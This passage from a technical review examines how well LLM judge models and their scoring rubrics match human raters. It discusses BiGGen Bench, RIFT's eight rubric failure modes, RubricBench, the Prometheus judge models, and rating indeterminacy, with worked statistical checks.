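| Planning | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| Instruction following | 0.895 | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.413 |
| Refinement (improving a draft) | 0.634 | 0.578 | 0.561 | 0.421 |
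| Multilingual | not reported | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.459 |
| Tool use | 0.734 | 0.551 | 0.446 | 0.412 |
| Theory of mind | 0.656 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.371 |
| Average | | 0.623 | 0.578 | 0.471 |

Noise in the human scores is unlikely to explain the low correlations for tool use, because raters agreed with one another better there than in most areas. A company that wanted a judge for tool use and relied on the average of 0.623 would overestimate how well the judges match human raters in that area.

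The admission test makes all these correlations hard to interpret. Workers passed only if their scores had a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's scores for the same answers. Kim and colleagues wanted to exclude people who gave almost everything a 3, and in 1,000 simulations no such rater passed. But the rule also excluded careful people who disagreed with GPT-4, so the correlations probably overstate how well GPT-4 matches people in general. The agreement among raters is probably too high as well, since it seems to have been calculated only for workers who passed.

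Kim and colleagues also looked for a bias towards long answers. Across 78,795 judgments by GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation between length and score was only 0.05, which they take as strong evidence that the evaluation is robust to this bias. This follows only if human raters' scores also barely depend on length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models the differences between human and judge scores on BiGGen Bench using 14 features of the answers, such as headings, sentiment and creativity. Length had the largest coefficient for all seven judges, so judges and people seem to treat length differently.

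### Specific and general criteria

The team tested whether instance-specific rubrics are worth the effort. Two judges scored the answers with a general criterion from MT-Bench, with the broad skills from FLASK, and with each item's own rubric. Both judges' scores correlated most strongly with human scores when they used the item's own rubric. An open judge with the specific rubrics did better than GPT-4 Turbo with the general criterion. The FLASK skills did worse than the general criterion, although FLASK's own experiments had favoured them.

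The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the human raters presumably used the item's rubric too. A judge that receives the same instructions as the raters should match them better, even if the instructions are bad. A fairer test would compare the judge's scores with something that doesn't depend on the rubric, such as which answer people prefer when given no criteria.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

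BiGGen Bench's reviewers marked rubrics as bad but had no common list of reasons. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Three experts each labelled 85 rubrics, giving 255 annotations. The rubrics came from two human-written collections and three generated ones, and covered tasks such as coding, creative writing and research reports. The experts wrote free-form critiques of some rubrics, from which GPT-5.2 drafted categories of failure. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, until they found no new kind of failure.

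The result is eight failure modes in three groups. Reliability failures make graders likely to disagree because the criterion is subjective, bundles several requirements (non-atomic), or requires graders to check a fact without stating it (ungrounded). Content validity failures are criteria that are misaligned or too rigid, and criteria that are missing. Consequential validity failures make the scores less useful because a bad answer can easily earn full marks (hackable), good and bad answers get similar scores (low signal), or the rubric counts the same quality twice (redundant). The examples in the table are based on the paper's, and the percentages are the shares of rubrics in which experts found each failure.

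| Failure mode | Prompt | Faulty rubric | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Summarise a study | 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Summarise an article | 10 points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Add up 30 invoices | 10 points for correct totals, with no totals given | 42.1% | 46.7% |
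| Misaligned or rigid | Write a haiku about winter | 5 points for at least five academic citations | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points only for tone and grammar | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Hackable | Give a recommendation | 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, relevant or not | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| Low signal | Return only a database query | Points for helpfulness and tone | 21.1% | 40.0% |
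| Redundant | Write an essay | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding | 26.3% | 23.3% |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics. With so few rubrics, the differences in the last three rows and those for ungrounded and missing criteria could easily be due to chance. The other three differences are large enough to take seriously. Experts found generated rubrics vaguer and more often bundled, and human-written ones more often too strict or aimed at the wrong thing.

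Qi and colleagues also found that, on two of the generated collections, judges disagreed with human preferences more often when the rubric had more failures. The correlation was 0.16, so the number of failures accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Counting failures may be too crude, because a missing criterion can ruin a rubric while a redundant one may do little harm.

### Whether experts and detectors agree on failures

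In a final round of labelling, pairs of experts agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. Agreement was lowest for "misaligned or rigid", at 80%, because the experts differed on what counts as too strict. It was highest for "hackable" and "low signal", at 93%. These percentages are all consistent with three people labelling ten rubrics. If the sample was that small, the gap between 80% and 93% reflects disagreement on only two more rubrics. The experts had also developed the categories together, so people with only the written definitions would probably agree less.

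Expert review is slow, so Qi and colleagues built automatic detectors, including a prompt that asks GPT-5.2 to find the failures. They compared the detectors with expert labels on 50 new rubrics, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision *P* is the share of flagged rubrics that have the failure, and recall *R* is the share of rubrics with the failure that the detector flags. The best F1 score was 0.86, for subjective rubrics, but subjective criteria were so common that a detector could do nearly as well by flagging everything. If 73% of the rubrics were subjective, as the table suggests, flagging every rubric would give a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.85. The GPT-5.2 detector scored 0.75 on misaligned or rigid rubrics, where flagging everything would give about 0.54, but it scored zero on hackable rubrics.

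Models that apply a rubric consistently may still be of little use for judging whether the rubric is good. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, applied the RIFT categories to HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 criteria that physicians wrote and vetted. GPT-5.4 flagged 65% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, and a majority of five detector models flagged 56%. The detectors agreed little on which criteria were faulty, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of failure. The same models had kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 when they judged whether answers met the criteria.

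### RubricBench

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rubric's quality affects a judge's verdicts. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, each with a human preference, and wrote a checklist rubric for every prompt. Two annotators independently drafted each rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and removed subjective or unnecessary criteria. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria.

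Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of each judge's choices that matched the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
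| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Guessing would give 50%, so two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. They kept many in which the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long as the better one, and others on which judge models had reasoned badly. The low scores therefore don't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary pairs, where human rubrics would probably help less.

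On these pairs, though, the gain was 22 to 28 points over the judges' own rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed around 57% however many rubrics it generated, but rose from 75% with two human criteria to 85% with eight.

Human evaluators also did worse with generated rubrics, which makes it harder to blame the gap on the LLM judges. Two people chose between answers for 100 of the prompts and were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. As a judge, Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people without a rubric, but people would probably have scored higher than 61% that way. The generated rubrics may have led them to choose answers they would otherwise have rejected.

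One prompt shows how this could happen. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The human rubric favours an answer that asks for the rate. Its three criteria are that the answer identifies the missing information, avoids calculating with guesses, and asks for the information. An answer that meets one will usually meet all three, which is close to what Qi and colleagues call redundancy. The human rubric also leaves the judge little to decide, because the annotators have already chosen asking over estimating. That choice is contestable, since some users would be happy with an estimate at a stated 3%. Human rubrics can raise accuracy by making such choices for the judge. This is useful, but the higher accuracy is then weak evidence of how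 well the judge assesses quality on its own.

The judge still made some errors with human-written rubrics. In one case, it noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every criterion, so the judge had to make up a reason for preferring one.

### Generated and human-written rubrics

Zhang and colleagues also compared the content of the generated and human rubrics. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The paper calls the share of unmatched criteria a hallucination rate, but a criterion can be sensible without appearing in the human rubric. The matching was also strict, since it counted a criterion as a miss if it was much broader than the human one. Two annotators drafted each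 rubric independently, so the team could have measured how much their drafts overlapped, but the paper doesn't report this. If one annotator's draft recovered only 60% of the other's criteria, the best generation method's 54% recovery would look quite good.

The prompt used to generate rubrics may explain part of the gap. One prompt printed in the paper requests a checklist to test whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". Such a checklist rewards compliance even when a model should refuse the request. With this method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25% of the safety pairs using its own rubrics and on 91% using human ones.

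Later work supports the view that the problem lay partly in how the rubrics were generated. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports generated rubrics that brought a judge within 0.3 points of its accuracy with human rubrics on RubricBench. The same judge scored 59.0% when it wrote its own rubrics, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% that way. Improving how the rubrics were produced therefore helped far more than using a stronger model. The exception was safety, where the judge scored 83.8% with the generated rubrics and 92.5% with human rubrics.

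Some results on RubricBench are not comparable with these. *Rubricon* (2026) counts only comparisons in which the two answers' rubric scores differ by more than 0.10, which left 46% to 62% of them, depending on the generation method. This filter removes the cases in which a rubric barely separates the answers, which are where "low signal" rubrics cause problems.

RIFT and RubricBench seem to disagree about whether human-written or generated rubrics are more often too strict. In RIFT, Qi and colleagues' experts found misaligned or rigid criteria in 63% of human-written rubrics and 20% of generated ones. In RubricBench, 7.7% of human-written criteria and 12.8% of generated criteria got the top score for rigidity. The methods differed, since RIFT's experts labeled whole rubrics and RubricBench used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate single criteria. The human-written rubrics differed too. RubricBench's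 annotators wrote short lists and a reviewer removed whatever was not essential, but other experts write much more. *Rubricon* reports that expert-written rubrics in four benchmarks average 7 to 31 criteria, depending on the benchmark. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), the expert rubrics in one finance benchmark list many facts that the question doesn't ask for. It therefore matters whether someone pruned a rubric, as well as whether experts wrote it.

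### Clear rubrics that measure the wrong thing

Experts can choose the right criteria and still give them the wrong weight. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure of content validity in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a test item is essential, and the content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n_e$ is the number who call it essential and *N* the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. A later version of *RIFT* compares this ratio with the points that experts had assigned to each criterion. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. A judge could mark every criterion in such a rubric correctly and still give the better answer the lower total.

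The way a rubric combines its criteria has a similar effect. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional award full points if the answer includes "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split these into separate criteria that shared the points, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 19 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. The ranking of six response models stayed the same when all of these criteria were split, so the choice matters mainly to people who use the scores themselves, for example to set a pass mark. The change in scores does not show that the original criteria were faulty. If any one of three treatments would help the patient, a physician may have good reason to give full points for naming one. Deciding that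 requires clinical knowledge, because it cannot be determined from the criterion's wording or the shift in scores.

Very specific criteria can penalise correct solutions that use a different method. Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefits of instance-specific rubrics with a maths problem from BiGGen Bench, in which the task is to find the product of three positive integers whose squares add up to 560. The criterion is whether the solution repeatedly substitutes the variables to reduce 560. This works because all three numbers must be even, so a solver can halve them and divide 560 by 4. Doing this twice leaves 35, which is 1 + 9 + 25, so the original numbers are 4, 12 and 20, and their product is 960. But only 23 positive integers have squares below 560, so a solver could also find the answer with equal certainty by trying the combinations. That solution would probably lose points under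 this criterion. Two graders would easily agree on the deduction, and a judge that gave the solution full marks would count as less accurate.

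## How closely judges' scores match those of GPT-4 and of people

Most published evidence for judge models comes from studies that assume the rubrics are valid and measure how closely a judge's scores follow the gold scores. The best-known figures come from the Prometheus papers of 2023 and 2024. The models in those papers are now several generations old, so the figures are no longer much help in choosing a judge, but they still illustrate well how much a result can depend on who supplied the gold scores.

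### The first Prometheus models

Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus from Meta's open chatbot Llama-2-Chat in two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the gold scores. For Feedback Bench, the gold scores are the intended scores on the half with unseen rubrics. For the other benchmarks, they are the scores GPT-4-0613 gave after reading the answers.

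| Judge | Feedback Bench | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, trained on FLASK | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.847 | 0.457 | 0.293 | 0.367 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
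| GPT-4-0314 (March 2023) | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4-0613 (June 2023) | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

In the last three columns, the bottom row compares GPT-4-0613 with itself on repeated runs, so it shows how repeatable the gold scores are. The noise in them is too small to explain why Prometheus 13B reached only about 0.47 on these benchmarks.

On Feedback Bench, Prometheus 13B scored 0.860 and GPT-4 scored 0.743. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to Prometheus's training on answers produced by the same procedure as the benchmark's. They suggest that its results were lower on other benchmarks because the prompts differ. The training prompts are long and detailed (one comes from a city planner who wants a new way to deal with traffic and air pollution), whereas the other benchmarks use short ones, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics.

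This is probably only part of the reason, because judges that had never seen the training data also did worse on the other three benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat 70B each dropped by about 0.24 on average from their Feedback Bench results, and Prometheus 13B dropped by 0.39. Feedback Bench is easier for all of these judges, most likely because its intended scores are evenly spread. Prometheus's familiarity with that kind of prompt and answer may explain the rest of its drop.

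The model in the second row supports this reading. Kim and colleagues trained it on 30,000 scored answers from the part of FLASK not set aside for testing. It then beat Prometheus 13B on FLASK, but on Feedback Bench it was hardly better than the untrained model. They conclude that someone who needs a judge for a single task may do best to train it on that task. It also follows that a judge's result on a benchmark close to its training data is a poor guide to its results elsewhere.

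### The comparison with people on 45 items

Kim and colleagues report in their abstract that, on 45 items, Prometheus 13B's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Kim and colleagues drew the items at random from Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and the unseen half of Feedback Bench, after leaving out mathematics and coding. Each item had its own rubric. Nine annotators read the rubric, the prompt, the answer and the reference answer, and then scored the answer from 1 to 5. They also chose the better of two judges' written feedback. The annotators were split into three groups, and each group compared a different pair of judges.

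Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for Prometheus's narrow lead over GPT-4: human error, and their omission of mathematics and coding, where GPT-4 would be hard to beat. An example in their appendix shows how much that omission could matter. The task is to write a C++ program that counts how often a particular word appears in a file. WizardLM-13B's program overwrites the word it is looking for with each word it reads, so it counts every word in the file. GPT-4 detected the bug and gave the program 3 out of 5, but Prometheus described it as correct and efficient and gave it a 5.

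The layout of the annotation page may also have affected the human scores. The page showed both judges' feedback, including their scores, below the question about the score. Kim and colleagues told the annotators to answer the questions in order, but anyone who scrolled down first would have seen, for instance, that both judges had given the photosynthesis answer a 3. The effect can't have been overwhelming, because two of the three groups also saw GPT-3.5 Turbo's feedback, and its scores still had a low correlation with the human scores.

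The annotators preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They usually rejected GPT-4's feedback for being too general, and Prometheus's for being too critical. But only three people compared these two judges, on 45 items each, so there were at most 135 comparisons. With that many, 58.6% is about two standard errors above an even split. (A standard error is the typical size of the error from using a limited sample.) The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because three people reading the same texts don't give independent verdicts.

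### How precise the human result is

A 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how much the two correlations could have changed with a different set of 45 items. Correlations near 1 have lopsided errors, so the usual method first converts the correlation *r* with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of *z* is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.154 for 45 items. For Prometheus, *z* is 1.457. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 1.154 to 1.759, which converts back to correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. The same steps give 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.11 to 0.61 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

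So the study is good evidence that Prometheus matched these annotators better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did on items of this kind. It doesn't show which of Prometheus and GPT-4 matched them better, because a gap of 0.015 is far too small to be reliable with 45 items. The calculation assumes that the items are independent, that the scores are close enough to a normal distribution, and that each item had one human score. The paper doesn't report how Kim and colleagues combined different annotators' scores. The intervals also account only for the choice of items, and different annotators might have moved the correlations further.

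### Whether the 45 items were typical

Both judges' scores had such high correlations with the human scores that they must also have matched one another fairly well. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two judges' correlations with the same human scores, the correlation between the judges is at least

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For 0.897 and 0.882, the lowest possible correlation between the two judges is 0.791 − 0.208, or about 0.58. Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores. Prometheus's scores are 26° from the human scores and GPT-4's are 28° from them, so the two judges' scores can be at most 54° apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

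This minimum would occur only if the two judges deviated from the human scores in opposite directions, with Prometheus too harsh wherever GPT-4 was too lenient. If their deviations were unrelated, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.79, and it would be higher if they shared some faults.

On the full Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, however, the correlation between Prometheus 13B and GPT-4 was only 0.47. In 45 items drawn at random from a set with that correlation, the correlation would be 0.58 or more about 15% of the time and would almost never reach 0.79. The 45 items were therefore probably easier to agree on than most items in those two benchmarks.

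There are at least two possible reasons. The first is that leaving out mathematics and coding removed items like the C++ program, on which the judges disagreed. It didn't remove every hard problem, since the annotators still saw the puzzle about the man and the pole, on which the judges also disagreed. The second is that some items came from Feedback Bench, where bad answers are as common as good ones. But this second reason probably isn't enough. On Feedback Bench, the judges' correlations with the intended scores were 0.860 and 0.743, so if their errors were unrelated, the two judges' scores would have a correlation of about 0.64.

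People must have agreed fairly well on these items too. A judge's correlation with human scores can't normally exceed the square root of those scores' reliability, so a correlation of 0.897 requires a reliability of at least about 0.80. Averaging several annotators' scores could achieve this, but the paper doesn't report how well the annotators agreed.

All of this assumes that Kim and colleagues compared both judges with the same human scores on the same items. If they compared each judge only with the scores from groups that had read its feedback, the two sets of human scores would partly differ, and the minimum of 0.58 would not hold exactly.

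### Prometheus 2 and a larger comparison with people

The second Prometheus paper compares judges with many more human scores. Kim and colleagues started from two of Mistral's open models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They trained one copy of each to score single answers and another to compare pairs of answers, then merged the weights of the two copies. The table gives Pearson correlations for most of the 13 judges they tested. Each column heading names the benchmark and the source of the scores that the judges were compared with. GPT-4 in this table is GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version. Auto-J is an open judge model from another team.

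| Judge | Feedback Bench: intended | FLASK: people | FLASK: GPT-4 | FLASK: Claude 3 Opus | MT-Bench: GPT-4 | MT-Bench: Claude 3 Opus | Vicuna: GPT-4 | Vicuna: Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 0.592 | 0.317 | 0.388 | 0.402 | 0.178 | 0.228 | 0.350 | 0.463 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.377 | 0.448 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.396 | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.673 | 0.420 | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.551 | 0.539 | 0.566 | 0.579 |
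| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.437 | 0.396 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.335 | 0.349 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.637 | 0.473 | 0.430 | 0.370 | 0.432 | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.262 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.847 | 0.348 | 0.352 | 0.331 | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.484 | 0.528 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.404 | 0.477 | 0.492 | 0.534 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.882 | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.517 | 0.666 | 0.654 |
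| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.898 | 0.555 | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.665 | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.635 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.788 | 0.573 | 0.736 | | 0.717 | | 0.694 | |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.753 | 0.679 | | 0.736 | | 0.717 | | 0.694 |

Prometheus 2 8x7B has the highest correlation on Feedback Bench, 0.898, but its correlation with people on FLASK is only 0.555, compared with GPT-4's 0.679. The original Prometheus 7B falls furthest, from fourth of the 13 judges on Feedback Bench to tenth with people on FLASK, behind Mistral 7B, which had no training as a judge. The two rankings are similar among the nine judges that aren't Prometheus models. So Feedback Bench seems to measure something useful about judges in general, but it greatly overstates the quality of judges trained on the same kind of data.

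In the study with 45 items, Prometheus 13B did about as well as GPT-4 and much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. On FLASK, its scores match people's about as closely as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do (0.449 and 0.450), and much less closely than GPT-4's. The 2023 paper contains a similar result for the human votes on MT-Bench. Kim and colleagues had the judges score both answers in each pair and checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score, with ties as a third possible outcome. Prometheus 13B was right for 57.7% of pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 57.1% and GPT-4 for 63.9%. Guessing would be right for about 34%.

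These larger comparisons don't refute the smaller one, because the judges' task was different. FLASK has 12 broad rubrics, and its reference answers come from older datasets. For the MT-Bench votes, the judges had only a general criterion and no reference answer. Prometheus may well do better with a detailed rubric and a good reference, which is what its makers designed it for. But the 0.897 figure doesn't justify expecting Prometheus to match people on other tasks as well as GPT-4 does.

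The choice of gold scores also affects how large the improvement from Prometheus to Prometheus 2 appears. Kim and colleagues report that the new models beat other open judges by 0.2 on all the benchmarks for scoring single answers. The 8x7B model does lead the better of Auto-J and the original Prometheus by about 0.2 when GPT-4 supplies the gold scores, but by 0.08 when people supply them. It leads its own starting model, Mixtral 8x7B, by 0.11 to 0.18 with GPT-4's scores and by 0.14 with people's.

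### When one model supplies the references, the gold scores and the training data

Prometheus was trained on feedback and scores written by GPT-4. On Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, it was also given reference answers by GPT-4 and tested on how closely its scores matched GPT-4's. If GPT-4 has a bias unrelated to quality, such as scoring answers higher when they cover both sides of a question, Prometheus may learn it from the training data. The reference answers may strengthen the bias, and sharing it will bring Prometheus's scores closer to GPT-4's.

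A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a judge's scores and the gold scores each consist of true quality plus errors, and that quality and errors vary equally (each has a variance of 1). If the judge's errors have nothing to do with the errors in the gold scores, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$\frac{1}{1+1} = 0.50$$

Now suppose that half of the error variance comes from a habit the judge shares with the gold scorer. The correlation rises to

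$$\frac{1+0.5}{1+1} = 0.75$$

In both cases, the judge's correlation with true quality is 0.71, but the judge looks much better when it makes the same mistakes as the gold scorer. A developer who cared only about the benchmark result would even benefit from copying those mistakes on purpose.

Kim and colleagues answer the worry about relying on GPT-4 by showing that strong judges agree with one another. Claude 3 Opus comes from a different company, yet its scores correlate with GPT-4's at 0.69 to 0.74 on the three benchmarks that both scored. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 70B and the original Prometheus agree much less with GPT-4, Claude or people. If GPT-4's scores mostly reflected its own peculiarities, Claude's scores would probably not match them so closely.

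The training results support this defence. Prometheus 2 7B was trained on GPT-4's judgments, and on FLASK its correlation with GPT-4 is 0.17 higher than that of the untrained Mistral 7B. But its correlation is also 0.17 higher with people and 0.12 higher with Claude. If it had only picked up GPT-4's quirks, we would not expect its scores to move closer to people's as well.

On the other hand, GPT-4 and Claude agree more with one another on FLASK (0.736) than either does with people (0.679 and 0.573). They may share habits that people lack, which is plausible for two models that learned from much of the same text. But noisy human scores would produce the same pattern. If the only thing that the two models and the human scores have in common is true quality, the correlation between the models should be

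$$r_{12} = \frac{r_1 r_2}{\rho}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the models' correlations with the human scores and ρ is the reliability of the human scores. With 0.679 and 0.573, this gives 0.736 if ρ is about 0.53. Human scores on a five-point scale could well be that noisy. If they were more reliable than that, the two models must share something besides quality, and this shared part will count in a judge's favour whenever either model supplies the gold scores. A second round of human scores for the same answers would help to decide between the two explanations.

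Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench have no human scores on their rubrics, so agreement among models is the only evidence that their gold scores are right. GPT-4's results on other benchmarks are somewhat reassuring. It matched people better than any other judge on FLASK, and GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with human scores on BiGGen Bench. But with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, one judge could easily match GPT-4 more closely than another does while matching people less closely.

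### Agreement with human votes

Taking gold labels from people avoids this circularity, but the results can still be hard to interpret. Norman and colleagues had their 21 judges choose between paired answers without an instance-specific rubric. They used MT-Bench, which has human votes; JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers; and RewardBench, whose makers designated one answer in each pair as better. The newest models date from early 2026, and for models with step-by-step reasoning, they switched it off or restricted it.

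On MT-Bench, every judge's exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa, with an average gap of 39 points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which they put at about a third on MT-Bench. But if chance agreement were a third, an exact agreement of 0.85 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78, and they report about 0.48.

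On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the chance correction explains the gap between exact agreement and kappa. Guessing would be right half the time, so Claude Haiku 4.5's exact agreement of 0.937 should correspond to a kappa of 0.874, and the reported kappa is 0.873. The same calculation comes close to the reported kappa for most judges on JudgeBench, and it is far off only on MT-Bench.

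The likely reason is the tied pairs, which exact agreement leaves out and kappa seems to include. Suppose that a fifth of the pairs are ties, that A and B are otherwise equally common, and that a judge never declares a tie. If the judge is right on 85% of the pairs with a winner, it is right on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is

$$\frac{0.68 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.47$$

This is almost exactly the value Norman and colleagues report for such a judge. Their advice to report kappa beside exact agreement is sound whether or not ties explain most of the gap. If they do, a low kappa on MT-Bench means that the judge chose a winner in many cases where people saw none, not that most of its correct verdicts were luck. Whether this matters to a user can depend on how the judge breaks ties. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots is better loses little if the judge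 breaks ties at random, but it would be misled if the judge always broke them in favour of the longer answer.

The ranking of the judges also depends heavily on the benchmark. The largest shift is 14 places according to the paper's abstract and 15 according to its detailed table. Among the other judges, MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third to 13th. More than half of the judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks.

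Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the kappas of all 21 judges lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. With 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a single kappa is probably around 0.015. Comparisons between judges are somewhat more precise than this because all the judges saw the same pairs, but a difference of a few places still means little. On JudgeBench, kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, and the gap between the top and bottom judges is far too large to be noise.

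The narrow range of scores on MT-Bench can hide large differences between judges. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench they improve from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. The newer models are clearly better at recognising correct answers, yet they agree with the human votes only about as much as GPT-4o does. One explanation is that the votes limit how much a better judge can gain, because people might vote differently on some pairs if asked again, or may have preferred a pleasant answer to a correct one. Another is that the models became better at checking mathematics and code but not at judging anything the voters cared about. Both are reasons not to treat agreement with human preferences as a general measure of how well a model judges.

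### When more than one score is reasonable

The photosynthesis answer could reasonably get a 2 or a 3, but tests that use gold scores usually treat each answer as having one right score. Suppose a careful person considers both scores defensible and enters a 3 because the form allows only one score. One judge also considers both defensible but enters a 2. A second judge considers only 3 and 4 defensible and enters a 3. The usual test counts the first judge as wrong and the second as right, even though the first judge and the person consider the same scores defensible.

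Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how much damage this does. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where one rater can reasonably accept several ratings of the same item, unlike ordinary disagreement, where each rater is sure of a different answer. It can arise because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. Raters can show this indeterminacy if they are asked to mark every rating they find reasonable (a response set), but not if they must pick only one (forced choice).

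The mechanism is simple for a question with two options, such as whether a comment is toxic. Let $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of raters who accept only "yes" and $\theta_{\text{both}}$ the share who accept either option. If a fraction *f* of the undecided raters choose "yes" when they have to pick one, the share of "yes" answers will be

$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_{\text{yes}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$$

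Suppose 20% of people accept only "yes", 50% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. If those who accept both split evenly when forced to choose, 35% of people will answer "yes". A judge model whose repeated answers reflect the same distribution of views, but which always picks "yes" when it accepts both, will answer "yes" 50% of the time. Another judge model might never accept both and answer "yes" 35% of the time. It would match the forced-choice data perfectly, even though it misses that 30% of people accept both answers.

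Collecting more forced-choice ratings doesn't help, because many combinations of $\theta_{\text{yes}}$, $\theta_{\text{both}}$ and *f* would produce 35% "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' underlying views can be recovered from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several ratings seem reasonable, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

This matters when someone uses the judge to make decisions. A moderator may want to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. In the example, 50% of people could (20% plus 30%), so the comment should be removed. But the forced-choice figure is 35%, so a judge that reproduced it perfectly would leave the comment up. Guerdan and colleagues argue that the moderator should decide how to treat such borderline comments, and that response sets allow this. With forced choice, the raters have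 already decided, perhaps in a way the moderator would not want.

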